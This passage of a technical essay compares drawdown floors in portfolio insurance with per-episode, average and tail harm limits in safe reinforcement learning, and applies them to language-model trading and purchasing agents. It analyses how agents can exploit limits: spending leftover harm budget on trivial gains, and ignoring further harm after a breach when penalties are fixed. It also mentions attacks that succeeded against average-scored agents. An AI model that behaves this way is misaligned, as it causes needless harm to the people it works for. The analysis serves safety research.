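Cherny and Obłój (2013), in *Optimal portfolios of a long-term investor with floor or drawdown constraints*, proved that a fixed floor does not lower the best achievable long-run growth rate, provided that the investor can guarantee the floor with only part of the starting wealth. The investor sets that part aside and invests the rest as if there were no floor. For example, someone with 100 dollars might keep 80 in cash and invest 20. If the investment grows tenfold, they end up with 280 dollars instead of 1,000. That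 is a large difference for anyone who needs the money soon, but the investor always has at least a fifth of what investing everything would have produced, so the effect on the average annual growth rate shrinks toward zero as the horizon lengthens.

### Turning the limit into a preference

A drawdown limit does reduce long-run growth. Cherny and Obłój (2013), in *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model*, worked out the cost by converting the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. If the investor's utility from wealth $x$ is $U(x)$ and starting wealth is $x_0$, the drawdown problem has the same best long-run value as a problem with no limit and the utility

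$$U\big(F_\lambda(x)\big), \qquad F_\lambda(x) = x_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{1-\lambda}$$

For an investor who maximises growth, $U$ is the logarithm, and $\log F_\lambda(x)$ equals $(1-\lambda)\log x$ plus a constant. The drawdown limit therefore multiplies the growth rate by $1-\lambda$. In the example above, the unconstrained investor's wealth outgrows cash by 8% a year, and a 20% drawdown limit cuts this to 1.6%. An investor who kept a constant 40% in the risky asset would outgrow cash by 2.88% a year, but would eventually suffer a drawdown of more than 20%.

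The conversion also produces the strategy. The investor imagines a second account that follows the best unconstrained strategy, and makes the real cushion rise and fall by the same percentages. Both accounts start at 100 dollars. If the imaginary account falls to 50, real wealth falls to 90, and if it falls to 10, real wealth falls to 82. Real wealth can't reach 80 unless the imaginary account loses everything. If the imaginary account doubles to a new peak, real wealth rises only to about 115.

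A designer cannot replace the limit with a suitable reward alone, because the two problems have the same value but different best strategies. An agent that only maximised the modified utility would earn the same long-run score but could still have arbitrarily large drawdowns. The designer also has to apply the conversion to the agent's positions.

### Becoming stuck near the floor

Low risk near the floor also means slow recovery. At 82 dollars, the investor in the example holds only 4 dollars of the risky asset, so a 10% rise earns 40 cents. The portfolio would need thirteen such rises in a row to return to its high-water mark of 100 dollars. Nielsen calls the region just above the floor a "dead zone", in which a portfolio can become almost stuck.

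Fluctuations make this worse. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall multiplies the cushion by 1.2 and then by 0.8, which leaves 96% of it. After ten such pairs, a third of the cushion is gone, even though the asset has lost less than a tenth of its value. This happens because the rule makes the investor buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

A portfolio that ends up at or below the floor is held entirely in cash, because the rule then permits no risky investment, and it can no longer earn back the capital it lost. Mancinelli, in *Managing cash-in risk within Portfolio Insurance strategies*, calls the danger of this happening after a sudden drop "cash-in risk". The portfolio can take risk again only with outside intervention, such as new money or a restart of the high-water mark.

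### What one sudden loss can do

These guarantees depend on assumptions about how prices move. In Grossman and Zhou's model and the simplest models of portfolio insurance, prices never jump and the investor adjusts the position at no cost after every tiny movement. Cherny and Obłój allow prices to jump downwards, but only if no single jump can wipe out the imaginary unconstrained account.

Cont and Tankov (2007), in *Constant Proportion Portfolio Insurance in presence of Jumps in Asset Prices*, point out a paradox in the continuous model. A higher multiplier raises the expected return and never brings any risk of breaching the floor, so there seems to be no reason not to raise it forever. In practice, the price can drop before the investor has time to sell. If the risky asset falls by a fraction $x$ in one step, the investor loses $x\,k\,(W-F)$, which is more than the whole cushion whenever

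$$x > \frac{1}{k}$$

On Black Monday, 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%, according to Bernhardt and Eckblad's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. With a multiplier of 2, an investor with 100 dollars and a floor of 80 would have held 40 dollars of shares and finished the day with about 91 dollars. With a multiplier of 5, the same investor would have held 100 dollars of shares and finished with 77.40, below the floor.

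Starting further from the floor would not have helped. An investor with a multiplier of 5 and 200 dollars has a cushion of 120 dollars, so the rule allows 600 dollars of shares, most of them bought with borrowed money. The same fall would have cost 135.60 dollars and left the investor with 64.40, below the floor of 80. For a given fall, whether a sudden loss breaches the floor depends only on the multiplier, and the breach is deeper after a run of good results.

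Cont and Tankov estimated the risk of breaching the floor from ten years of daily share prices up to December 2006. To keep the probability of a breach within five years at 5%, an investor could use a multiplier of about 5.5 for Microsoft shares or 6 for General Motors. Choosing a multiplier this way makes the floor a chance constraint, because the investor accepts that it will sometimes be breached. The size of the loss matters too. The two companies' shares had similar probabilities of a breach, but the expected loss given a breach was much larger for Microsoft, because its shares had performed better and the strategy would have built up a larger position before the fall.

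A floor can still hold with certainty when trades happen at intervals. Hsieh (2026) proved in *On Control of Drawdown* that a position preserves the drawdown limit if and only if its worst possible loss in the next step, including trading costs, is no larger than the cushion. Checking one step ahead wasn't enough for the warehouse robot that jammed in the aisle, but it is enough here because an investor can always move to cash and lose nothing further.

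The result also shows how much an investor gains by tracking the cushion. Suppose the worst daily fall is 10% and the drawdown limit is 20% over 252 trading days. An investor who keeps a constant share of wealth in the asset has to survive the worst fall every day, so the share can be at most 0.9%. An investor who tracks the cushion could hold up to 200% of wealth in the asset on the first day, since a 10% fall would then use up the full 20%. If that fall happened, the investor would have to stay in cash from the second day on.

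Hsieh compared the best policies of both kinds using daily returns on a US stock fund and a long-term government bond fund from January 2015 to July 2026. Tracking the cushion gave a higher average return at every drawdown limit above zero. But the simulated days came from the same sample that defined the worst case, so no simulated fall could be worse than the policy was designed to withstand. The sample also begins long after Black Monday, so the guarantee would not cover another fall of that size.

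Klass and Nowicki showed in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (2005) that Grossman and Zhou's rule can lose its long-run growth advantage when the investor trades at discrete intervals.

### The rule in trading agents

The idea applies most directly to language-model agents that trade, because their wealth has a market price and they can usually stop. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that bets on real-world events. Ordinary code outside the model blocks new bets once the drawdown exceeds a threshold. The stakes depend on total wealth rather than on the cushion, so they shrink only slightly as losses approach the threshold. With a threshold of 20%, the agent would still bet 81% of its usual stake after a drawdown of 19%, but nothing after one of 21%. Open bets can also lose more after the halt.

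In a replay of past decisions, the agent earned 15.9% on its stakes, while betting a fixed amount on every promising forecast lost 10.7%. The full system made only 42 bets, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the drawdown halt from that of the other rules.

*Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency system that gradually cuts its positions, by at most 40%, as the drawdown grows. The system switches these cuts off in rising markets. Because at least 60% of the position stays exposed however large the loss becomes, the method reduces drawdowns without creating a floor.

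Live trading results show how much the choice of floor matters. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models each traded with 10,000 dollars for 34 days, and all of them lost money. One was 15.5% ahead at its peak but finished 4.4% below its starting value. A fixed floor at 80% of the starting capital would have left it with a cushion of 1,560 dollars. A floor at 80% of the peak would have left only 320 dollars, so the model would have had to cut its risk much further. Yet this model had the smallest loss of the six, as well as the deepest drawdown.

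### A budget that gains cannot restore

An investor who loses 10 of 100 dollars and then earns 10 has the full cushion back. A budget for harm usually can't recover this way, because harm is never negative and the remaining budget never rises. Its high-water mark is always the original limit, so the moving floor and the fixed floor give the same rule: put at most a fixed fraction of the remaining budget at risk at each step.

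If the purchasing agent followed this rule with a limit of 10,000 dollars and a fraction of one fifth, its first order could risk 2,000 dollars. If it lost that amount, its next order could risk 1,600. As long as the worst-case estimates are right, total losses never reach 10,000 dollars, so the agent also satisfies the almost-sure constraint. But it could never order a custom-made part with a worst-case loss of 4,000 dollars, even with its budget untouched. After ten such losses, it could risk only 215 dollars at a time, which may be too little for any useful order.

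Investors are cautious near the floor mainly because money above it can grow, so preserving some of it is worth giving up a risky gain now. This reason doesn't apply to an agent's unused permission to do harm, which doesn't grow and is worthless once the episode ends. In Castellano and colleagues' example, each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, so with a damage limit of 5, the best policy is to move left five times. An agent that may risk only a fifth of its remaining balance on each move would move left once and then stop with 4 units unused, because it could then risk only 0.8 units. Holding some of the budget back makes sense if better opportunities may come later or the charges for damage may be too low, but the theorems about growth don't establish either.

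A designer could add the agent's gains to its remaining budget. For a purely financial limit, that may be what the owner wants. If the agent saves 7,000 dollars on bearings and then loses 7,000 on deposits, the firm is no worse off. But it would be wrong to do this for harms that profit can't repair, such as injuries or the loss of customers' private data.

Many of an agent's worst actions are also all-or-nothing. An investor can buy half as many shares, but an agent can't always delete half a database table or sign half a long contract. The unchecked deletion from the first example could cost 50,000 dollars, five times the agent's limit. Cutting risk gradually doesn't help with such an action, so the agent can only refuse it or make it reversible first.

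Delayed information can have the same effect as a sudden fall in prices. Suppose the agent may risk a fifth of its balance on each order but learns about supplier bankruptcies only the next day. It could place six orders of 2,000 dollars while its recorded balance was still 10,000, putting 12,000 at risk. Chen's design avoids this by reserving the possible loss before each order, so the second order could risk only 1,600 dollars.

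### When many agents cut risk at once

Each investor's rule assumes that the investor's trades don't affect prices. But if many investors follow similar rules, their combined sales can push prices down further. A higher multiplier makes this more likely because it requires larger sales. After a 10% fall in prices, an investor who began with 100 dollars, a floor of 80 and a multiplier of 2 sells about 11% of their shares, compared with about 44% for a multiplier of 5.

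Many people held portfolio insurance partly responsible for Black Monday. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of a task force that investigated the crash recalls that investors were using portfolio insurance to manage between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares. In *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), the Boston Fed described the "Cascade Theory" as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. In this theory, an ordinary decline led portfolio insurers to sell stock index futures, which are contracts on the future level of the market. Futures became cheap relative to the shares themselves, so other traders bought futures and sold shares, and the decline continued. Bernhardt and Eckblad agree that portfolio insurance sped up the crash, but list it as one of several likely causes.

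Purchasing agents could create a similar spiral. If a supplier misses one delivery and a hundred agents all cut their deposits with it on the same day, the supplier may run out of cash and fail, and every agent that still has a deposit there loses it. Each agent's worst-case loss then depends on what the others do, so none of them can calculate it from its own cushion alone. Bernhardt and Eckblad note that after the crash, exchanges introduced temporary trading pauses for rapid sell-offs. An operator with many agents could likewise limit how fast they withdraw from one supplier as a group, but some agents would then have to keep more at risk than their own rules allow.

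## Is a limit on every episode worth its cost over a limit on average?

In the simplest comparison, a limit on every episode does not reduce average reward. Castellano and colleagues simulated their left-or-right agent, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage with each move left. With a limit of 5 units of damage in every episode, it goes left five times and stops. For the average limit, they used a policy that has the same probability of going left at each move, which is 5/6 for a limit of 5. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 units of damage, but under the second, damage varies widely between episodes, and the probability of at least $k$ units is $(5/6)^k$.

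| Damage in an episode | Limit of 5 in every episode | Average limit of 5, fixed probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% of episodes | 17% of episodes |
| More than 5 | 0% | 33% |
| 20 or more | 0% | 2.6% |
| Average over the worst 10% of episodes | 5 | 17.6 |

The average limit also permits the steadier policy, which averages 5 units of damage too, but it gives the agent no reason to choose that policy. In the variant where going left does damage only 60% of the time, both policies average 8.3 units of reward. The policy with the strict limit always earns at least 5, while the other earns less than 5 in 43% of episodes.

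A limit on every episode gives up a lot of reward when the same damage yields more reward in some episodes than in others. Suppose each unit of damage yields 3 units of reward in half of all episodes and 1 unit in the rest. An agent that may do 5 units of damage in every episode averages 10 units of reward. An agent limited to 5 units on average can do 10 units of damage in the higher-reward episodes and none in the others, which averages 15 units of reward. The strict limit therefore reduces the average reward by a third, but it also halves the damage in the worst episodes.

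A tail limit is a compromise between a limit on every episode and a limit on average. It caps the average harm over the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). With a tail limit of 5, the policy with a fixed probability could go left only about 55% of the time and would earn 1.2 units on average, while an agent that tracks its balance would still earn 5.

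### The Sauté RL comparisons

In 2022, Sootla and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit on learned policies. They tested Sauté RL, which limits harm in every episode, against Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), all of which limit average harm. In most tests, they trained each method five times from different random seeds and ran each trained policy 100 times.

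On the pendulum task, the Sauté policies never exceeded the limit of 30, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO each exceeded it in some runs. Sauté versions of two algorithms that plan with a learned model also stayed within the limit but lost some performance.

Sootla and colleagues designed the double pendulum task, which had a harm limit of 40, so that doing it well caused harm. The methods with an average limit learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and to avoid harm when starting from others. Their average harm was acceptable, but some runs looked like those of an agent with no limit. Sauté RL performed best overall, and its average harm was about 95% of the limit, so it was not especially cautious.

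The remaining tasks were a robot arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and two wheeled or sliding robots that must get past a hazard to a goal. The figures below come from training, and higher scores are better. The CVaR method limits the average of roughly the worst 1% of episodes.

| Method | Reacher, limit 10: score | Harm: mean / 99th percentile | Point robot, limit 20: score | Harm: mean / 99th percentile | Car robot, limit 20: score | Harm: mean / 99th percentile |
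|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | −60.85 | 18.2 / 19.4 | 2.89 | 16.2 / 55.1 | 2.96 | 19.9 / 68.0 |
| Lagrangian | −61.15 | 6.4 / 14.9 | 2.96 | 19.2 / 55.1 | 2.91 | 16.7 / 64.1 |
| CPO | −60.88 | 10.0 / 13.2 | 2.93 | 17.9 / 58.0 | 2.91 | 16.8 / 73.0 |
| CVaR | −60.91 | 7.8 / 17.4 | 2.90 | 0.9 / 33.0 | 2.72 | 1.0 / 39.0 |
| Sauté RL | −61.35 | 4.5 / 9.1 | 2.77 | 0.2 / 0 | 2.81 | 0.2 / 0 |

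On the two robot tasks, Sauté RL scored 3% to 6% below the Lagrangian method and removed nearly all the harm. The CVaR method came close on those tasks, but its worst episodes still went well over the limit, and it failed on Reacher.

The test favored the strict limit in several ways, so its advantage may be smaller than it looks. On the robot tasks, Sootla and colleagues set the limit near the average harm of an agent with no limit, so it barely constrained the methods that applied it to the average. A fairer comparison would have used a method with an average limit of 0.2, the average harm that Sauté RL reached. Since harm is never negative, the share of episodes with harm of 20 or more can't exceed the average divided by 20, so that method would have broken the limit of 20 in at most 1% of episodes.

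Sootla and colleagues also fixed the position of the hazard, because random placement might have produced "unsolvable problems". They tuned only Sauté RL on the robot tasks, though they had tuned the Lagrangian method on Reacher and the double pendulum.

### Later comparisons are less favourable

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used navigation tasks whose layout changes every episode. They called a policy tail-safe if its worst 10 episodes out of 100 averaged no more than the limit of 25.

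They first tested five standard methods that limit average harm. None was tail-safe on any of three tasks, and harm in the worst episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. But almost all of the methods also missed their own average limit, which weakens the evidence against average limits. Only CPO met its limit, and only on the easiest task. Its average harm there was 19, but its worst episodes averaged 139, and it earned a reward of only 2.9 while three of the other methods earned about 25.

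Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter approaches in 38 training runs, including four runs in the style of Sauté RL. With all four approaches, the agents gave up the task as the penalties grew, and their reward fell towards zero, but their worst episodes were still unsafe, averaging more than about 130. Each setting had only one training run, so the four Sauté-style runs are weak evidence about Sauté RL, but they suggest that its success in 2022 depended on the easier layout.

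The penalty in Sauté RL may have contributed to its failure. The penalty is the same at every step once the balance is negative, so the agent then gains nothing by avoiding further damage unless it can end the episode early. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other three approaches failed without that rule, and Tetteh and Fleming don't isolate a cause.

The results were much better for simulated legged robots with a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, penalises the predicted cost of bad outcomes. The table compares it with SAC-Lagrangian on two of the speed-limit tasks and two navigation tasks.

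| Task | OQ-SAC: reward | Mean harm | Worst 10% | Lagrangian: reward | Mean harm | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| Ant (running) | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | −0.2 | 55 | 475 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |

On Ant, the method with an average limit was tail-safe and earned more reward. On HalfCheetah and another running task, a version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost instead of tail cost was tail-safe in every training run. Lagrangian methods also became tail-safe when given a stricter average target, though with only one training run each. So a tight enough average limit can sometimes replace a tail limit.

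The task seems to matter more than the type of limit. A legged robot can run well below the speed limit, and OQ-SAC stayed within the harm limit in every HalfCheetah episode that Tetteh and Fleming examined. On one navigation task, PointButton1, only 7% of episodes combined low harm with high reward. When they varied the number of hazards on another task, average harm in the worst episodes rose from 41 with one hazard to 177 with eight, while reward barely changed. With sixteen hazards, reward collapsed as well. The hazard comparison used only one training run per setting. Also, every task whose worst episodes were safe was a running task, so something else about running could explain the difference.

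*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) tested 175 trained policies, covering seven methods and five tasks. Of these, 18, or about one in ten, stayed within the limit on average but exceeded it in the worst 5% of episodes. Each policy had only 20 test episodes, so the "worst 5%" was a single episode, and more testing could well raise the count.

Hou and colleagues' results also show how much the reward lost by making the worst episodes safer varies between tasks. One method, CPPO, gives extra weight to the most harmful episodes in training. On a navigation task it earned 9% less reward than a Lagrangian method and cut harm in the worst episodes by a factor of 38. On a hopping task it earned 83% less and cut that harm by a factor of 11. In both cases average harm fell at least as much as harm in the worst episodes, so CPPO reduced harm overall but did not make it more even across episodes. The harm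 was an artificial penalty for large movements and unusual sensor readings, and the researchers did not retune the Lagrangian method for it.

### What zero violations can establish

"Probability one" is a claim about every possible episode, and no finite test can confirm it. If a policy breaks the limit in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of seeing no violation in $N$ independent runs is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that $N$ clean runs can't rule out with 95% confidence:

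$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 500 runs without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 0.6%. A firm running 1,000 episodes a day at that rate would see six violations a day on average. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, it would need about three million clean runs.

The 500 runs in a typical Sauté RL test also came from five different policies. They bound the average violation rate of those five, but they are much weaker evidence about any one of them or about the next policy trained with the same method. Even if all five training runs produce a good policy, the method's true rate of producing bad ones could be as high as 45%.

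Testing an almost-sure limit is still useful because a single violation shows that the limit doesn't hold. Average limits are easier to test when harm is frequent and moderate. In the left-or-right example, 500 episodes would measure the average damage to within about half a unit. But tests of average limits can also miss rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 50,000 dollars adds 50 dollars to the average loss, and 500 episodes would include no such loss 61% of the time.

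The theorem for Sauté RL requires an infinite penalty. For finite penalties, Sootla and colleagues proved only that the best achievable cost approaches the ideal as the penalty grows, and they note that the resulting policy may not approximate the safe one in some settings. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the almost-sure constraint a fundamental limitation of Sauté RL that can cause problems for dynamic programming and probably for deep reinforcement learning.

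A hard check on each action doesn't guarantee zero failures either. With Tomashevskiy's shield, the collision rate was still about one in 145. The shield's guarantee covers a measure of closeness to other cars and assumes that an acceptable fallback action always exists, but some traffic situations have none.

### When a strict limit stops all work

A strict limit is fragile because the smallest safe balance depends on the worst possible loss, however unlikely. Suppose every payment by the purchasing agent has a one-in-a-million chance of letting a fraudster empty an account that holds 50,000 dollars. The smallest safe balance for any payment is then 50,000 dollars, so an agent with a limit of 10,000 dollars can never pay anyone. The expected loss from this risk is five cents per payment, which would fit easily within an average limit of 300 dollars a day.

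If doing nothing is safe, the agent can meet the strict limit only by doing nothing. If doing nothing also carries some chance of disaster, for example because a machine may fail without a new part, no policy meets the limit. The theorem for Sauté RL then doesn't apply, because every policy has an infinite cost. Training with a finite penalty would still produce a policy, and the firm would get no warning from the procedure that the limit was impossible to meet.

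An average limit can also be impossible to meet. In a grid world that Brahmanage and Kumar tested, no policy could meet the average limit once the agent's moves went wrong often enough. But an average limit can still be met with some noise, whereas a strict limit can become impossible to meet as soon as one bad outcome has any chance of happening.

In practice, the firm would probably leave the fraud out of its model. With 200 payments a day and 250 working days, it would then face about a 5% chance each year of the loss its limit is meant to exclude. It would have accepted a chance constraint without choosing the probability. It is better to state an acceptable probability, because people can then debate whether 5% is too high.

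### Which harms suit which limit

An average limit suits small harms that add up in one account, such as late deliveries, minor repairs or refunds. It works well when there are many episodes and their outcomes are mostly independent. Over a thousand episodes, the fixed-probability policy would do about 5,000 units of damage, and the total would rarely differ from that by more than 350.

However, agents that share a model may make the same mistakes. If all thousand episodes had the same outcome, there would be a 2.6% chance of at least 20,000 units of damage in total. The average limit would still formally hold, but the damage could bankrupt the operator. A limit of 5 units in every episode would cap the total at 5,000 even in this case.

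A limit on every episode suits harms that nobody can undo or offset, such as an injury, a leak of private data or a loss that would close the firm. It also requires a safe way to stop and a believable bound on the worst outcome of each action. Language-model agents can safely stop short of many dangerous actions by asking a human or leaving a file alone. Fewer of these actions have a believable bound, because it is hard to say how much harm an email or a software update could lead to.

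When a harm is irreversible and cannot be ruled out, its probability per episode needs a limit, and that limit should be lower when there are more episodes. A 0.1% chance of disaster may be acceptable for one episode, but over a thousand independent episodes it gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

A firm can also combine limits. The purchasing agent could have a limit of 300 dollars a day on average for routine losses and a cap of 10,000 dollars on any single day. The cap would matter only on unusual days, so it would probably reduce reward only a little.

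### A test for language-model agents

These experiments used simulated robots and toy problems. Language-model agents choose actions differently, and different things can go wrong. In the closest evidence for such agents, Pan and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when their system scored a step by its average outcome instead of its worst outcomes. That comparison changed how the system scored a single step but left what the limit required over a whole episode unchanged.

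A decisive test would give the same model the same tasks under a limit on every episode and under a series of average limits, from loose to very tight. The tight limits matter most because the Sauté RL figures and Tetteh and Fleming's results suggest that a tight average limit may work as well as a limit on every episode. Researchers would compare how much useful work the model did under each limit at equal rates of serious harm. They would run the test in a sandbox and plant disasters with known probabilities, so that they knew the true risks and didn't have to wait for rare accidents.

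Some tasks should have a safe way to finish, and in others every useful action should carry some risk. The strict limit ought to do well on the first kind and stop work on the second. If it also did badly on the first kind, the method would be at fault, as it may have been in the navigation tasks.

The test would have to be large. Distinguishing a 1% violation rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,700 episodes under each limit, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need several models, since five clean training runs are weak evidence that a sixth will be clean. The strict limit would be worth the trouble of tracking a balance if it allowed clearly more work than a tight average limit at the same rate of serious harm. Otherwise it would add only complexity.

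## Does an agent take risks because it has budget left?

A limit stops an agent from doing too much harm, but it gives the agent no reason to stay well below the limit. Unspent budget is worth nothing when the episode ends, unless the reward includes a term for it. Without such a term, the best policy uses the last of the budget for any positive reward, however small.

Suppose an agent may do at most one unit of damage in an episode and receives three offers, one after another. Accepting an offer does one unit of damage, so the agent can accept only one. The value of each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent can't go back to an offer it has refused.

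At the last offer, the agent should accept anything, because refusing earns nothing. The last offer is worth 0.5 on average, so with two offers left, the agent should accept the current one only if it is above 0.5. In general, if $V_n$ is the average reward from $n$ remaining offers and $X$ is the value of the current one, then

$$V_n = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(X, V_{n-1})\big] = \frac{1 + V_{n-1}^2}{2}, \qquad V_0 = 0$$

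and the agent should accept whenever $X$ is above $V_{n-1}$. With three offers left the threshold is 0.625, and with ten left it is about 0.85.

The agent is selective early in the episode but accepts any offer at the end if it still has budget. It reaches the last of three offers with its budget intact in 31% of episodes, and in about 3% of all episodes it does a full unit of damage for a reward below 0.1. This policy earns the most reward the limit allows, so an agent can follow it without preferring risk.

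### Efficient use and needless harm

Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on why the firm set the limit. If the firm allows 10,000 dollars a day for losses because it has worked out that this is the right amount to risk, an agent that uses the whole sum is doing what the firm intended. But the firm might mean the sum as a ceiling for unusually bad days, and then it would not want the agent to lose 2,000 dollars at five o'clock to save 50 dollars on bearings.

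Liebman and Mahoney's (2013) definition of wasteful spending separates the two cases. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, a study of government agencies, they call spending wasteful if the return on the last dollar is less than what that dollar costs society. Similarly, harm by an agent is needless if the gain from it is smaller than the loss to the people harmed. If that loss is 0.3 per unit of damage in the example above, accepting an offer of 0.9 is efficient and accepting one of 0.05 is needless, though each uses one unit of the same budget.

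A limit alone can't make this distinction, because it caps total harm without putting a penalty on each unit. The shadow price doesn't supply that penalty either, because it falls to zero when the agent has more budget than it can use, which is when the agent is most likely to cause needless harm.

### What changed when the agent could see its balance

In a double-pendulum experiment, Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from one agent and showed it to another. The agent that couldn't see its remaining budget left some unused and did its task worse, while the agent that could see it used nearly everything. Sootla and colleagues also tried six penalties for exceeding the limit of 40, ranging from 0 to 100,000, and average harm was between 37.6 and 38.4 every time. With a penalty of 1,000, nine runs in ten had harm between 37.1 and 39.4.

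Sootla and colleagues present this as evidence that an agent needs to see its balance to perform well. An agent that doesn't know how close it is to the limit has to leave a margin, which reduces its reward. But making the balance visible also raised harm from well below the limit to just below it. Performance and harm rose together because the researchers designed the task so that doing it well causes harm. They didn't put a value on a unit of harm, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the better performance was worth the added harm.

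An agent that can see its remaining budget doesn't always take more risks. On the task in which the point robot must get past a hazard, the Sauté agent could see that it had 20 units to use but used almost none, and it scored only 4% less than an agent with no limit. The robot could usually go around the hazard, so it had little to gain from causing harm.

In a few runs, the Sauté robot seems to have done less of its task to stay safe, even though it had almost its whole budget left. So trained agents don't reliably learn to use the budget in the mathematically optimal way. Whether they use it seems to depend mostly on whether causing harm helps with the task, and on whether they learned to take advantage of that during training.

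### After the limit is broken

An agent that has gone over its limit may have even less reason to avoid harm. Suppose the purchasing agent has lost 12,000 dollars against a limit of 10,000 and has six steps left. If the penalty is fixed at 200 a step, its remaining penalties will total 1,200 whether it loses nothing more or another 50,000 dollars.

After a breach, Sauté RL replaces the ordinary task cost with a penalty, so the agent is indifferent to further harm and its behaviour depends on what it learned earlier in training. A design that keeps the task reward and subtracts a fixed penalty is worse, because further harm doesn't increase the penalty but finishing the task still earns reward. The best policy is then to take every order that earns reward, however dangerous.

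One alternative is to end the episode as soon as the agent breaches its limit. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) does this and gives the agent a final reward $r_e$. The paper proves that if $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy for the shortened task is also the best policy for the original task with its limit. For example, if the agent loses one point per step until it finishes and has 20 steps left, breaking the limit on purpose could save it 20 points, so $r_e$ has to be below −20.

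Ending the episode also saves training time, since the agent doesn't have to learn about situations it should never be in. For a deterministic task with 100 states, 40 of which are forbidden and inescapable, Sun and colleagues' bound implies that the worst-case loss of reward during learning is at least 1.6 times as large without early termination. But ending episodes early means the agent sees fewer states. In their maze, where lava ends the episode, an agent that moved at random rarely got far from its starting point. Sun and colleagues add a memory-like component to help the agent generalise to places it has seldom visited.

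Outside a simulator, somebody must be able to stop the agent safely. A purchasing agent can stop ordering, but a car can't always stop safely where it is. An agent that was never trained on what happens after a breach also hasn't learned to limit the damage, which it may need to do if the shutdown fails.

Another alternative is a penalty that grows with the overrun. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, compared several such penalties with fixed ones for language-model agents with budgets of tokens, steps or calls to other software. They trained the agents mainly on everyday digital tasks, such as managing accounts in simulated apps. The table shows how the reward for completing a task depends on how much of its budget the agent used. The last column gives the average gap, in percentage points,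 between the share of tasks a method solved within budget and the best share any method achieved at that budget.

| Reward design | Uses 50% | 100% | 110% | 150% | 300% | Gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: no reward after a breach | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Gate-Neg: −1 after a breach | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Linear-Mag: penalty grows slowly | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 14.0 |
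| Sigmoid-Gate: penalty grows faster | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 3.8 |
| Dual: fixed part plus growing part, at its highest price | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Linear-Cost: a price on every unit | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 3.8 |

Under the gates, a run that uses 110% of its budget gets the same reward as one that uses 300%. Lamb and colleagues still found that overruns with these designs were comparatively small. Agents that have learned to finish inside a budget probably tend to miss it narrowly, and they use tokens and steps a few at a time. But a single action can cause great harm, for example when an agent that is one dollar over its limit deletes a database worth 50,000 dollars.

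A growing penalty won't prevent overspending if it grows too slowly. Under Linear-Mag, a success at three times the budget still earns 0.5, while a failure within the budget earns nothing, so the agent should overspend whenever that would complete the task. The penalty stops growing at twice the budget, so spending beyond that point doesn't reduce the reward any further.

Dual combines a fixed penalty for going over the limit with one that grows with the size of the overrun. The training method compares each run with the average of other runs on the same task and budget, so if every run in the group goes over the limit, the fixed penalty lowers all their scores equally and cancels out. Only the growing penalty can then teach the agent that a small breach is better than a large one. The same reasoning also applies to harm.

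Lamb and colleagues cap the penalty in Dual so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within it. That makes sense for tokens, because a user may be glad to have the answer even if it used extra tokens. A limit on harm requires a failure within budget to score above a success over it, and only Gate-Neg in the table does this. Gate-Neg generally had the highest share of runs that finished within budget without a cutoff, but on average solved 2.7 percentage points fewer tasks within budget than Gate.

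### Language-model agents with budgets of tokens and money

Lamb and colleagues also provide the nearest evidence on whether language-model agents use more when their budget is larger. They trained versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters and told each agent its total and remaining budget at every turn. Agents trained with rewards that depended on the budget generally used more tokens and steps when the budget was larger, most clearly on hard tasks, but their calls to other software changed little. Agents rewarded only for success were given the same information but used about the same amount whatever the budget.

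So the agents learned to respond to the balance because their reward depended on it, and seeing the balance alone didn't cause the extra spending. Most of that spending also seems to have been useful, since higher spending generally went with more completed tasks.

One result suggests that agents economise less when they have more steps to spend. Under a budget of 10 steps, three of the trained agents made about 1.9 software calls per step. Under a budget of 32, they made 1.5 to 1.6, so they needed more steps for the same number of calls. The extra steps may be useful, because an agent that makes fewer calls at a time can look at each result before deciding what to do next. Most of the comparisons used one training run per method, so small differences between methods mean little.

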